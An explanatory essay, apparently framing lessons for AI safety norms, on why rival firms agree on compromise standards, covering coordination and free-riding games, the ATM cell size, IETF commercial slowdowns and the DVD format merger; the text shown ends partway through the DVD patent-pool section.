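# How rival firms converge on compromise standards, and what this suggests for AI safety norms

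## What a compromise standard is and why rivals agree on one

A standard is a specification or requirement that many firms share. It may set the thread of a bolt so that any maker's nut fits, the messages two computers exchange when they connect, or the tests a company runs before using dangerous equipment. Rival firms write many of these standards together. They often settle on one that none of them would have picked alone, and it can stay in use for decades. Companies that build advanced AI systems have recently begun to write shared safety rules. Other industries have made such agreements for a long time, and only some have lasted.

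The official definition of a standard is narrower. *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019), a guide from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules for common and repeated use. Many specifications that engineers call standards don't meet this definition, because one company published them and the rest of the market followed. Both kinds are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

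Firms write standards for quite different purposes. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann 2010), a report for the British government, lists eight, from reducing product variety to protecting the environment. Two of them, compatibility and safety, give competing firms nearly opposite incentives. A compatibility standard is a shared specification that lets different firms' products work together. A safety standard is a shared minimum requirement for limiting harm, and each firm pays something to meet it. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe 2011) reports that roughly 43 percent of all American National Standards are for compatibility, and that much of the remainder cover safety and performance measurement.

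### Who writes standards

A standards body is an organisation in which interested parties write standards under fixed rules. Many are accredited by a national authority, which in the United States requires open participation, a balance of interests and a formal appeals process. A consortium is a standards group formed by selected companies, usually with fewer members and looser rules. In *Governing the Anti-commons*, Simcoe (2013) counts as consortia both the World Wide Web Consortium, which looks after a whole platform, and groups that exist for a single technology such as Bluetooth or the USB connector. In computing, consortia matter at least as much as accredited bodies. Farrell and Simcoe report that, of 250 compatibility standards one research team identified in a typical laptop, consortia wrote 44 percent, accredited bodies 36 percent and individual companies 20 percent.

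Formal standards bodies decide by consensus, which is less strict than unanimity. A standard passes only if no important party sustains an objection. Under ISO/IEC's guidance, a committee's leaders must hear a sustained objection and try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto, and the leaders judge whether consensus exists. Most accredited American bodies apply this rule through a supermajority vote and a formal reply to every good-faith objection. Simcoe notes that ISO, IEC and two European bodies relaxed their definition of consensus from unanimity to two thirds at a time when faster consortia were drawing work away from them.

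A standards body usually cannot force anyone to use the standards it publishes, so whether firms keep to an agreement depends mostly on what each firm gains by doing so.

### Why an agreed format holds itself up

Suppose two firms have each developed a format for the same kind of product. Firm 1 owns format X and Firm 2 owns format Y. Customers want products that work together, so if the firms launch different formats, both will have negligible sales. In each cell below, Firm 1's gain comes first.

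| | Firm 2 adopts X | Firm 2 adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adopts X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Farrell and Simcoe use a game of this form. Both firms gain *C* from sharing a format, the firm whose format wins gains a further *D*, and each gets only *B* if they choose different formats. In the table, *C* is 2, *D* is 1 and *B* is 0. As long as *C* is larger than *B*, both firms choosing X and both choosing Y are Nash equilibria, meaning neither firm can gain by switching alone. Firm 2 prefers Y, but once Firm 1 has settled on X, Firm 2 gets 2 by choosing X and 0 by choosing Y, so nobody has to enforce the shared format.

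*C* is large because of the network effect, which is the benefit each user gains when more people use the same technology. Some of this benefit is direct, since a messaging program is more useful when more people can receive the messages. Some is indirect, since a format with many users attracts more films, games or accessories, which attract more users.

Firms disagree because of *D*. A firm with an installed base (the equipment, software and habits already built around its design) wants a standard that preserves it. A firm whose engineers are six months ahead on one design wants that design chosen, and its rivals have reason to stall. A firm with patents in a proposal hopes to collect royalties on them. Firms also fight over which parts to standardise at all, since each wants its own speciality to stay distinctive and everyone else's to become a commodity. A single meeting can settle the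 matter when *D* is close to zero, but each side has more reason to hold out as *D* grows.

But holding out can leave the firms with incompatible formats. If both must commit without knowing the other's choice, then in the symmetric equilibrium each launches its own format with probability 3/5. They match only 48 percent of the time, and each can expect a gain of 1.2, well below the 2 that a firm gets by giving in completely.

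This leaves room for a compromise. Imagine a hybrid format, a little awkward to build, that gives each firm 2.2. The total of 4.4 is less than the 5 they would share under either pure format, so an engineer could fairly call the hybrid the worst of the three designs. Each firm still ranks it second, because Firm 1 prefers it to Y and Firm 2 prefers it to X. In theory the firms could do better by tossing a coin, which gives each an expected 2.5, or by having the winner pay the loser through licence fees. But few companies would stake a product line on a coin toss, and licence fees bring their own disputes.

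In the 1990s, two camps sold incompatible 56-kilobit-per-second modems, and the contest seems to have discouraged customers from buying either. Farrell and Simcoe recount that it ended when the industry adopted a protocol with elements of both technologies. In their account, firms can reach compatibility by negotiating, competing in the market, following a dominant company or customer, or building converters between systems. Theory suggests that committees reach a common standard more often than market contests do, but more slowly.

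In the format game, firms can coordinate through what economists call "cheap talk", meaning statements that bind nobody. As Simcoe explains, if a respected body endorses format X, each firm expects the others to adopt X, and adopting X is then its own best move.

### Why an agreed safety rule does not

Each of the two firms can also take a safety measure, which costs it 2. The measure makes accidents rarer, which is worth 1.5 to each firm, whichever one paid, because customers and governments tend to blame an accident on the whole industry.

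| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 complies** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Firm 1 does not** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If both firms comply, each collects 1.5 twice, once from each firm's compliance, and pays 2, which leaves 1. If only Firm 1 complies, it collects 1.5 and pays 2, so it loses 0.5, while Firm 2 collects 1.5 and pays nothing. If neither complies, both get 0. Both firms are therefore better off if both comply than if neither does. Yet whatever Firm 2 does, Firm 1 gains 0.5 by dropping the measure. It gets 1.5 instead of 1 if Firm 2 complies, and 0 instead of −0.5 if Firm 2 does not. Firm 2 has the same incentive, so neither complies and both get 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement fails because of free riding, which means benefiting from others' compliance without bearing the cost of one's own.

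The political scientists Abbott and Snidal (2000) make the same distinction between kinds of standards in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. They separate problems with a prisoner's dilemma structure, where one party's conduct harms others, from coordination problems that arise from network effects, and argue that the two need different mixes of public and private governance.

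Firms also free ride on compatibility standards, but they do it during the drafting. A study cited by Simcoe compared product catalogues with meeting rosters for an early Ethernet standard and found that only 71 of the 245 firms making products to the standard had attended technical committee meetings. The other 174 left the drafting to their competitors but still built to the standard, because a network card that doesn't meet it is useless. With a safety standard, firms are tempted to stop complying after it is drafted, and that temptation recurs every year.

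A non-binding promise from Firm 2 does not change Firm 1's best move, because Firm 1 gains 0.5 by dropping the measure whether or not Firm 2 keeps its word. Firm 1 will keep the measure only if the payoffs change, for example through a penalty of more than 0.5 for breaking the rule or through customers who pay more than 0.5 extra for a certified product. The second is roughly how a certification logo works when buyers know and value the brand.

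Repetition can also keep firms complying. Suppose two firms face the same choice every year, and each stops complying for good once it catches the other cheating. Steady compliance is worth 1 a year, while cheating is worth 1.5 a year until it is caught and nothing afterwards. If cheating is caught within a year, complying is the better choice for any firm that values a gain next year at more than a third of the same gain today. That condition is easy to meet, but if cheating stays hidden for three years, the threshold rises to about 0.69.

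Visibility matters a great deal, and violations of a compatibility standard are easier to see than violations of a safety norm. Standards groups hold "plug fests", where vendors connect their products and see what fails, which exposes devices that depart from the specification. A firm that skimps on a safety measure may look exactly like its careful rivals until something goes wrong. Punishment is awkward in both settings. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that long-lived fisheries and irrigation systems used graduated punishments. Simcoe had trouble finding anything similar among standards organisations, perhaps because shutting a firm out of a shared technology shrinks the network for everyone else. Expelling a firm from a safety agreement creates a different problem, because the firm still benefits from the industry's better reputation but no longer has to follow the agreement.

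Actual standards can mix the two games. A company that sells in thirty countries would like one set of safety paperwork instead of thirty, which is a coordination problem even though the subject is safety. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguish technical interoperability, where AI systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, where the rules of different countries or organisations deliberately overlap. Firms may therefore agree quite readily on a safety rule's format, vocabulary and reporting templates while still disputing the level of protection it requires.

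### How strict an agreement can be

Unlike formats, safety requirements differ in strictness as well as in kind. In an invented industry, six firms negotiate over a single number, where a higher number means a stricter rule. Each firm would walk away rather than sign a rule above its limit. The limits are 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

| Decision rule | Strictest level that passes | Firms that accept it |
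|---|---|---|
| All six must agree | 2 | 6 |
| Four of six must agree | 5 | 4 |
| The strictest three form a club | 6 | 3 |

If the decision must be unanimous, the firm with the limit of 2 sets the level for everybody. The result is a lowest common denominator, a standard no stricter than its least willing member would accept. If four votes suffice, the level rises to 5, which the firms with limits of 5, 6, 8 and 9 would all accept. The two outvoted firms may ignore a voluntary standard, which would then cover only four firms. If the three strictest firms set a standard without the rest, they can hold one another to 6, but not to 8, because the firm with the limit of 6 would leave.

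Which outcome is best depends on where the harm comes from. If we multiply each standard's level by the number of firms that adopt it, counting the firms outside as zero, the four-of-six rule scores highest with 20, against 18 for the club and 12 for unanimity. That calculation assumes that every firm's effort counts equally, but the main danger may be one catastrophe at the most careless firm. If the firm with the limit of 2 currently takes no precautions, the unanimous standard raises it from 0 to 2, while both stricter arrangements leave it at 0. A low floor can therefore be worth having even when five of the six firms already exceed it. If instead most of the danger lies with the three firms in the club, perhaps because they are the largest, a level of 6 from them is better than 2 from everyone.

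Some compatibility standards begin with a club of firms. Five companies (Ericsson, Intel, IBM, Nokia and Toshiba) founded Bluetooth, and the founders of USB included Compaq, Intel, IBM and Microsoft. Simcoe describes how such clubs agree on a specification among themselves before releasing it, and sometimes take it to a formal body afterwards for wider legitimacy. This works when the founders are big enough that outsiders gain by joining, so the club grows. In the safety game, however, each firm that joins makes it more comfortable for others to stay outside.

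*Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents* (Spulber, 2016) models an industry whose members vote on a technology standard and then compete in the market. The side of the market with more members has more votes but less bargaining power in trade. These two forces offset each other, so members vote unanimously for the efficient standard even when groups along the supply chain disagree. This suggests that committees don't always produce weak compromises. The result applies poorly to safety, however, because it depends on trade among the members, and outsiders harmed by an accident have no vote in the committee and no purchases to withhold.

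The oil industry seems closer to the unanimity row. In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), examined how the industry had been writing its rules. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, drafted safety standards for offshore drilling and also lobbied for the companies that had to meet them. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had increasingly stopped reflecting best practice and instead expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could easily reach. The Interior Department regularly adopted the association's standards as federal regulations, so standards that suited the least willing operators became law for the whole industry.

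The association rejected the commission's verdict. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) reports the objection of Erik Milito, its director for exploration and production, that the commission was judging a whole industry by one accident. The association also pointed to safety work already under way. The complaint has some merit, since the remark about the lowest common denominator came from an unnamed industry source. But the commission had evidence beyond the one accident. Between 2004 and 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were over four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. That comparison cannot separate the effect of weak standards from the effect of weak government oversight, but it does make it hard to blame the risk on the nature of the work.

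### The forms a compromise takes

Firms that disagree can sign the same document by taking the minimum or by looking for a midpoint. A midpoint is easy to find between numbers, such as 6 between 4 and 8. A midpoint between designs is a blend, as in the 56K modems, and blending adds complexity. Some choices have no midpoint, such as whether a country drives on the left or the right, where any mixture is worse than either.

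When rival designs can't be blended, or the blend would be too clumsy, a committee can standardise what the parties agree on and list the rest as options, so that each firm finds its own design in the text. Farrell and Simcoe describe such "vendor specific options", along with "frameworks" that standardise only the parts of a connection on which the parties can agree. This breaks the deadlock and makes converters cheaper to build later, but two products can both conform to the standard and still fail to work together. Options are riskier in a safety standard, because a firm that wants to save money will choose the cheapest one, so the standard in effect requires no more than that option does.

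Finally, rivals can agree on a word and leave its meaning open. The best-known example in standards concerns patents. A company whose patent covers part of a standard could demand very high fees once everyone depends on that standard, so most standards organisations ask members to promise licences on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Few of them define "reasonable". In the lawsuits over smartphone patents, as Simcoe describes them, patent owners typically argued that the promise obliged them only to offer a licence to any willing buyer. The firms that needed licences argued that it also ruled out court orders against their products and capped the fee at what the technology had been worth before the standard required it. Both readings fit the wording, which is presumably why both sides had been able to sign, but the disagreement then moved to the courts. Patents that their owners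 had declared to standards organisations were five to seven times as likely to be litigated as similar patents of the same age. Some of that gap must reflect how valuable such patents are, but Simcoe also partly blames organisations that never made clear what the promise meant.

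## Standards made by consensus: the ATM cell and the Internet Engineering Task Force

Asynchronous Transfer Mode, or ATM, is a method of carrying telephone calls, video and computer data over a single network. Telephone companies developed it in the 1980s for a planned worldwide digital network, and their international standards body, the CCITT, wrote the specification. ATM equipment divides everything it sends into small cells of equal size. Each cell has a 5-byte header for the routing label and a 48-byte payload for the user's data.

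ATM cells are small to prevent delays in telephone calls. On a common American line of the time, which ran at about 1.5 megabits per second, a 1,500-byte packet of computer data took nearly 8 milliseconds to send, and speech stuck behind several such packets would arrive too late. Splitting the data into small cells allows speech to be sent between them.

The CCITT's members agreed that cells should be small but disagreed about the size. American companies wanted a payload of 64 bytes and European ones wanted 32. A digital telephone call produces 64 kilobits per second, or 8 bytes per millisecond, so filling a cell takes several milliseconds. This delay makes echoes more noticeable, and removing them requires equipment called echo cancellers. European countries hoped that a short cell would let them do without echo cancellers on domestic calls. American calls travelled further, and American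 companies had already installed echo cancellers, so they cared more about how much of each cell the header used.

| Payload | Time to fill with speech | Header's share of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 4 ms | 13.5% |
| 48 bytes | 6 ms | 9.4% |
| 64 bytes | 8 ms | 7.2% |

Most of the Europeans eventually accepted the larger cell, but France and a few others held out, and around 1989 the committee settled on 48, the average of the two numbers. The internet engineer Brian Carpenter, who once had dinner with the study group's secretary, Jacques Saint-Blancat of IBM, writes in *Installed base momentum* (2023) that Saint-Blancat was proud of being the first person to write "48" in the meeting notes.

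Going from 32 to 48 bytes saves about two thirds as much header space as going to 64, for half the extra delay. But 48 was awkward for engineers because digital hardware is easier to design around powers of two. Dunn (1997), in *ATM*, quotes another engineer who recalled that the middle value made every manufacturer redesign its equipment. That may have made the compromise easier to accept, since no manufacturer had a head start.

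### Was 48 the worst choice?

Some internet engineers think the committee picked the worst available payload size. Carpenter remembers a 1991 report by Ramon Caceres showing that a payload of about 50 bytes would produce the most part-empty cells for the packet sizes then common on the internet. The evidence is shaky, because Carpenter (2024), in *early networking*, credited a similar finding to a different laboratory and could not locate the paper.

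We can check the claim with arithmetic. A 64-byte packet fits exactly into one 64-byte payload. With 48-byte payloads, it needs two cells, and the second carries 16 bytes of data and 32 bytes of padding. The table shows the percentage of transmitted bytes that are user data for several packet lengths found on early networks.

| Packet length | 32-byte payload | 48-byte payload | 64-byte payload |
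|---|---|---|---|
| 46 bytes | 62% | 87% | 67% |
| 64 bytes | 86% | 60% | 93% |
| 72 bytes | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| 1,072 bytes | 85% | 88% | 91% |
| 9,000 bytes | 86% | 90% | 93% |

For 64-byte packets, 48 bytes is by far the worst of the three payload sizes. It is the best for packets of 46 or 72 bytes, and falls between the other two for long packets. The best size therefore depends on the packet lengths a network carries. *A Critique of ATM from a Data Communications Perspective* (Cidon, Derby and colleagues, 1990) uses traffic measurements from several universities. At Delaware, 87 percent of packets were 64 bytes long, while at Berkeley the two most common lengths were 46 and 1,072 bytes. Even the result for 64-byte packets depends on the rules for reassembling packets. Under one set of rules, 4 bytes of each payload were used for bookkeeping, so a 64-byte packet no longer fits into a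 64-byte payload, and 48 becomes the best of the three.

Cidon and colleagues also compared the 53-byte cell with a 69-byte cell that the CCITT had considered earlier, and found that the difference was not very significant. They objected mainly to small, fixed cells in general. They had a stake in the matter, because they worked at IBM, which was developing a rival system that sent packets whole, but their arguments are easy to follow. In extreme cases ATM used the line little more than half as efficiently as whole packets would. And if the network lost one cell, the sender had to transmit the entire packet again. An 8-kilobyte packet becomes about 180 cells, so if a congested network drops 1 percent of cells at random, only about 16 percent of such packets arrive complete. With 64-byte payloads, about 25 percent would arrive complete, which is still too few to be useful.

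Small cells had defenders too. Greaves and McAuley (1992), in *Private ATM Networks*, argued that once equipment cuts up and reassembles packets automatically, cell size affects programs only through delay and variation in delay. They estimated that on a busy 100-megabit link, 99 percent of cells would wait less than about 0.2 milliseconds at each switch. Cells ten times as large would raise the wait to 2 milliseconds, which could disturb a phone call. They accepted that not everyone thought 48 bytes was ideal, but recommended it for private networks because the public network would use it.

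### Why ATM declined

ATM's supporters expected it to run everywhere, from the desktop to the long-distance backbone, but it didn't. In *A perspective on how ATM lost Control*, Crosby, Rooney and colleagues (2002) looked for the technological problems that contributed to this failure.

One complaint about ATM was that it wasted capacity. In *ATM Wide-Area Networks* (1996), Paul Ferguson of Cisco passed on figures from Jerry Scharf comparing ways to send the same internet traffic. With the usual framing method for long-distance links, 97.7 percent of the transmitted bytes were useful, compared with 82.6 percent for ATM, or 78.0 percent with an additional header that some networks used. A gap of 15 points matters to a company that rents expensive lines, although the same discussion includes the reply that FDDI, a respected office-network technology, used an encoding that was only 80 percent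 efficient. A 64-byte payload would have recovered only about 2 of those 15 points for long packets, and the table above suggests that it could have raised or lowered efficiency for short ones.

Meanwhile, faster links removed the reason for small cells. At 10 gigabits per second, a 1,500-byte packet passes in 1.2 microseconds, a delay far too short to disrupt a telephone call. Ethernet, the ordinary technology for office networks, also became fast while staying cheap and familiar. In one industry survey in the 1990s, users said they would buy Ethernet over ATM for a 100-megabit network if the price were the same.

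*What went wrong* (2009), a post on the ipSpace networking blog, points to a more basic difference between ATM and the Internet Protocol, or IP. ATM's backers meant it to replace the other technologies at its level of the network, whereas IP runs on top of all of them, including ATM, so an organisation could adopt IP without replacing what it already had. ATM did find a place in DSL, which brought broadband to homes over telephone wires. Bradner (2000) thought ATM suited such access links well, but blamed its supporters for assuming that one technology would meet every networking need.

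ATM would very probably have declined with 32-byte or 64-byte payloads too. The compromise reduced capacity for some users, but both sides of the argument shared the bigger mistakes.

### The war of attrition

The CCITT could split the difference because its members were arguing about a number. When two designs have no workable midpoint and neither side can pay the other to give way, each can only wait for the other to concede, which economists call a war of attrition.

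Suppose two firms sponsor rival designs. Winning is worth *D* more than losing, and every month without a standard costs each firm *c*. Firm 1 has to decide whether to hold out a little longer. If Firm 2 concedes at a rate of *h* per month, then holding out brings Firm 1 an expected gain of *hD* per month and costs it *c*. If *hD* were larger than *c*, Firm 1 would never concede, and if it were smaller, Firm 1 would concede at once. Both firms can remain undecided only if the two are equal, so in the symmetric equilibrium each firm concedes at the rate

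*h* = *c*/*D*.

The contest ends as soon as either firm gives in, which happens at a combined rate of 2*c*/*D*. The expected delay is therefore *D*/2*c*.

If *c* is 1 and *D* is 4, the firms can expect to wait 2 months. If *D* rises to 12, the expected wait is 6 months, and the deadlock has a 14 percent chance of lasting more than a year.

The waiting also uses up the whole prize. When *D* is 12, the two firms wait 6 months on average and each loses 1 a month, for a combined loss of 12. On average, neither does better than if it had conceded on the first day. Raising the cost of waiting, perhaps by setting a product launch date, shortens the delay but saves the firms nothing, because each month then costs more. They lose less only if *D* gets smaller.

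Even a slow committee can be better than letting the market decide. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) treated committee delay as a war of attrition, as Simcoe (2010) notes in *Standard Setting Committees*, and the theory that committees are slower but surer than markets comes from the same model. In the format game from the previous section, firms that launched products without knowing each other's choice could expect a payoff of only 1.2. If they fight a war of attrition in a committee instead, each can expect 2, the losing firm's payoff, even after waiting has used up the entire difference between winning and losing. That holds only if the market is still there when the committee finishes, and ATM's history suggests that it may not be.

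### How commercial interests slowed the internet's standards body

The theory implies that a committee should slow down as its members have more at stake. Timothy Simcoe tested this on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It began in 1986 with a meeting of 21 government-funded researchers. Commercial use of the internet was limited until 1991, but companies then arrived quickly. In 1993 about half the people on the IETF's mailing lists wrote from private-sector addresses, and by 2001 more than 80 percent did. Microsoft and AOL brought rival instant-messaging proposals to one committee while competing in that market.

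Anyone can take part in the IETF. Its working groups discuss drafts by email and at three meetings a year. The chair decides, without a vote, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which implies support from well over 51 percent of active participants. After a last call for comments, a steering group of about twenty people, mostly long-time participants, reviews the draft and decides whether to publish it.

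Simcoe collected all 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became standards, 553 were published as informational or experimental documents, and nearly all the rest expired. The standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision, rising from 490 days for those submitted in 1993 to 1,002 for those submitted in 2001.

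To measure commercial interest, Simcoe calculated what percentage of the email domains on each working group's mailing list in the year before a draft arrived were commercial (.com or .net). He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Commercial committees may have worked on harder problems than academic ones, so simply comparing the two would prove little. Simcoe therefore used the informational and experimental documents as a control group. These go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working groups, but the IETF does not endorse them and nobody has to follow them, so rival firms have little reason to block them. If commercial committees were slow only because their technology was complicated, both kinds of document should take longer there, but if firms were fighting over the endorsement, only the standards should take longer.

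Simcoe found that standards took steadily longer as the commercial percentage rose from 60 to 100, while the time needed for other documents hardly changed. His main estimate is the difference between those two slopes, after adjusting for the year, the type of technology and other features of the draft and the committee.

| Method | Extra days per percentage point of commercial participation |
|---|---|
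| All published documents | 7.8 |
| Only standards and other documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
| Only differences within the same working group | 5.4 |
| Correcting for drafts that changed category | 12.3 |
| Standards alone, without the control group | 4.2 |

An earlier draft, *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2008), gave a range of 5 to 8 days and concluded that the internet's commercialisation had added about seven months to a typical standard. The 2010 draft multiplies 7.8 days by a 30-point rise in commercial participation to get 234 days, or nearly eight months. The comparison within working groups would imply a little over five months. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Simcoe 2012) also links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain.

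But most of the slowdown seems to have had other causes. Standards took 49 days longer with each year, but the informational and experimental documents also slowed, by 31 days a year. Only the remaining 18 days a year are specific to standards. Over a decade they add up to about six months, which fits the other estimates fairly well.

The control group can look more contentious than it should, making the estimate too low, because authors who meet fierce resistance can give up on a standard and publish their draft as an informational document, as happened with one protocol after 48 revisions. To correct for this, Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version of each draft, since they suggest that its authors intended to write a standard. The estimate then rises to 12.3 days, but with a standard error of 5.9, so it is compatible with all the others. Simcoe's 2008 and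 2010 drafts also differ on where the conflict was worst. Both show a large effect in standards for applications, which sit closest to companies' products. The 2008 draft shows one in routing as well, whereas the 2010 draft describes the lower layers of the network as relatively peaceful.

### Concessions and quality

In a pure war of attrition, delay only reveals who is more stubborn. In Simcoe's own model, committee members keep improving their designs while they argue, so some delay is worthwhile, and whoever has the best design can offer the others concessions in return for their votes. The committee takes too long only if winning is worth more than losing and concessions are costly to make. If the winner could pay the others in cash, members would stop at the point that was best for the group. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because of antitrust law, so firms offer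 technical changes or cheap patent licences instead.

The gap between standards and other documents was about five months wider when a proposal had an academic or non-profit author, which supports this part of the model. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade. A large company can give way in one committee in return for support in another, but a professor who works on a single standard cannot. This result is much less certain than the main one, because the effect shrinks to about three months and is no longer statistically significant in the comparison within working groups.

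If delay comes from a search for better designs, slower standards should also be better. The 2008 draft tested this by counting how often later IETF documents, patents and journal articles cited each document. Standards that took longer, or went through more revisions, received more citations, but the pattern did not appear among informational and experimental documents.

This could mean that long arguments weed out poor designs, or that firms fight hardest over the standards they expect to matter, which would have been cited often anyway. Simcoe leaned towards the second explanation, for two reasons. Commercial participation made standards slower but had no visible effect on how often others cited them. And drafts that drew a lot of email before publication tended to draw citations afterwards, so participants apparently knew in advance which ones were important. The analysis, which the 2010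 draft reduces to a footnote, is weak evidence that arguing for longer produces a better standard.

Simcoe suggests that the same conflicts could delay certification programmes and codes of conduct, but adds that the problems there may instead arise after agreement, when firms have to comply. The IETF is a good place to study delays in reaching agreement because its standards need little enforcement.

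### Letting a neutral party break the deadlock

A committee could avoid the war of attrition by tossing a coin on the first day. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) analyses when that would be an improvement, assuming that each sponsor knows how good its own proposal is but the others do not. In that case, waiting helps to select the better proposal, so which method is better depends on whether the gain in quality is worth the delay.

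Suppose each of two proposals is equally likely to be strong or weak. An immediate coin toss will choose a weak proposal over a strong one a quarter of the time. If the firms wait instead, the sponsor of a weak proposal will tend to concede earlier, because it gains less if its design becomes the standard. But if both sides are still holding out after several months, both proposals are probably strong, and waiting longer will reveal little.

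Farrell and Simcoe found that a neutral participant who breaks deadlocks can produce a better outcome than either an immediate coin toss or an unlimited war of attrition, even without knowing anything about the quality of the proposals. For example, a chair could let the argument run for a while and then choose at random. The choice shouldn't come too soon, because sponsors of weak proposals will wait for it if they expect it shortly.

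A committee can also try to make winning less valuable, for example by requiring cheap licences for any patents in the standard. This shortens the delay, and Farrell and Simcoe found that it can also give firms more reason to improve their designs before the bargaining starts.

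## DVD and Blu-ray: one format war settled by compromise, one fought out

In the mid-1990s, two groups of companies developed incompatible discs that were the size of a music CD but could hold a feature film. Sony and Philips, which had created the CD together, announced the MultiMedia Compact Disc (MMCD) in December 1994. A month later, a larger group led by Toshiba, Matsushita and Time Warner announced the Super Density disc (SD), with support from several Hollywood studios. The groups merged their designs into the DVD before selling either disc. Ten years later, many of the same companies tried and failed to agree on a successor, and they sold rival discs until one side gave up.

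### How the two sides merged their designs

Computer makers also wanted the new disc, for storing data. *The History of DVD (Part 2)* (Wolpin, 2007) describes how Alan Bell, an optical disc expert at IBM, came to chair a Technical Working Group with members from IBM, Apple, Compaq and Microsoft, and later Hewlett-Packard. The group announced that it would endorse neither format. In May 1995 it published nine objectives, including a single format for televisions and computers, the ability to read existing CDs, and no compulsory cartridge (*Requirements For Future High-Capacity Compact-Disc Format Announced By Computer Industry Technical Experts*, Business Wire, 1995). It also urged the rivals to combine their formats.

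This appeal had little visible effect. According to the trade magazine TWICE, Sony and Philips first offered to divide the market, with SD for films and MMCD for data, and then proposed a unified standard, which the SD group rejected. Wolpin writes that in late July Bell privately told both sides that IBM was ready to endorse SD. Sony then agreed to compromise if the disc used Sony's modulation code, which converts data into the pattern the laser reads. On 18 August, Sony and Philips sent their offer to the presidents of the SD companies.

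Those companies were reluctant to accept because they seemed to be winning. In September both sides argued their case to the working group in Hawaii. The SD engineers complained that Sony's code would reduce capacity by more than a quarter of a gigabyte, while Sony and Philips called the SD code too experimental. The computer makers didn't need the extra space, so IBM endorsed the merged design. The seven electronics companies in the SD group met on 15 September and voted five to two in favour. Toshiba's Taizo Nishimuro wanted a unanimous decision, which the group reached after eight hours.

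Wolpin's account relies partly on participants' memories, but *Electronics Firms Settle Differences in Design of New CD* (Ramstad, 1995) also reported IBM's threat on the day of the agreement.

Toshiba's side supplied the DVD's basic structure, two 0.6-millimetre discs bonded together, and its method of correcting errors. Sony and Philips supplied the modulation code. Parker (1995), in *High Density CD Format Compromise Reached*, credits 3M with the technology for reading two layers of data from one side.

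Each DVD layer held 4.7 gigabytes, compared with 5 for SD and 3.7 for MMCD. At the DVD's average data rate, that is about 133 minutes of film, nine fewer than SD would have held and 28 more than MMCD. In the Los Angeles Times' *Agreement Reached on a New Format for Video* (1995), Bell called the merged design technically stronger than either original. Bell had brokered the deal and was not a neutral judge, but Ramstad reports that IBM had thought Sony's code better even while threatening to back Toshiba's disc. Unlike the committee that chose ATM's 48-byte payload, the DVD's engineers could take whole components from each side instead of averaging them.

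### How a large customer changes the bargaining

IBM's threat mattered because both sides wanted to sell discs and drives to the computer industry. In the war of attrition described in the previous section, each side waits in the hope that the other will give in, and a large customer can remove that hope.

Suppose winning the contest is worth 10 to a camp and losing is worth 2, because the loser can still make players under licence. Fighting reduces each camp's payoff by 1, and a merged design is worth 5.5 to each. If each camp thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, it values holding out at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 − 1 = 5.8 and refuses to merge, though the two estimates can't both be right. If each put its chances at 50 percent, holding out would be worth only 5 and they would merge without outside help.

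Now suppose that IBM's support gives a design a 90 percent chance of winning, leaving a camp that fights IBM's choice with 10 percent.

| IBM's position | Value of holding out for Sony's camp | Value of holding out for Toshiba's camp | Value of merging for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no side | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Ready to back Toshiba's disc | 1.8 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Backs the merged disc | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

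The working group's statement in May left both camps in the first row, because neither learned that its own disc would lose computer sales. IBM's threat in July moved them to the second. Sony's camp now stood to do better by merging, or even by conceding outright (worth 2), than by fighting, but Toshiba's camp had less reason to merge than before. If IBM had stopped there, it would probably have got a single format through Toshiba's victory. In September IBM endorsed the merged disc, which made holding out unattractive to Toshiba's camp as well.

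The group's public neutrality probably helped too. Wolpin quotes Toshiba's Koji Hase praising Bell as "very fair", and both sides were willing to explain their technology to a group that owned neither format. Bell resembled the neutral participant in Farrell and Simcoe's model, except that Bell could judge the proposals and enforce the judgement with a large buyer's threat.

### Dividing the patent income

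The companies agreed on the disc before they agreed on who would collect the royalties, although Ramstad reports that billions of dollars were at stake. When nine of them announced the final specifications in December 1995, they said they would discuss a joint patent licence. According to TWICE, everyone thought a single licence would be best for the DVD, but the two camps never agreed on its terms. They set up separate patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together. Pioneer, formerly on Toshiba's side, joined Sony and Philips, while Thomson licensed its patents alone.

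The U.S. Department of Justice reviewed both pools for antitrust problems and set out their terms in two letters, *Response To Koninklijke Philips Electronics, N.V.'s, Sony Corporation Of Japan's* (1998) and *Response To Hitachi, Ltd.'s, Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd.'s, Mitsubishi Electric Corporation's* (1999).

| | Philips, Sony and Pioneer | Toshiba, Matsushita, Time Warner, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and JVC |
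|---|---|---|
| Fee per player | 3.5% of the price, at least $7 ($5 from 2000) | 4% of the price, at least $4 |
| Fee per disc | 5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| How members share the income | Agreed amounts per unit, regardless of how many patents each owns | A formula based on how often products use each member's patents, the patents' age and, for discs, whether the feature is compulsory |

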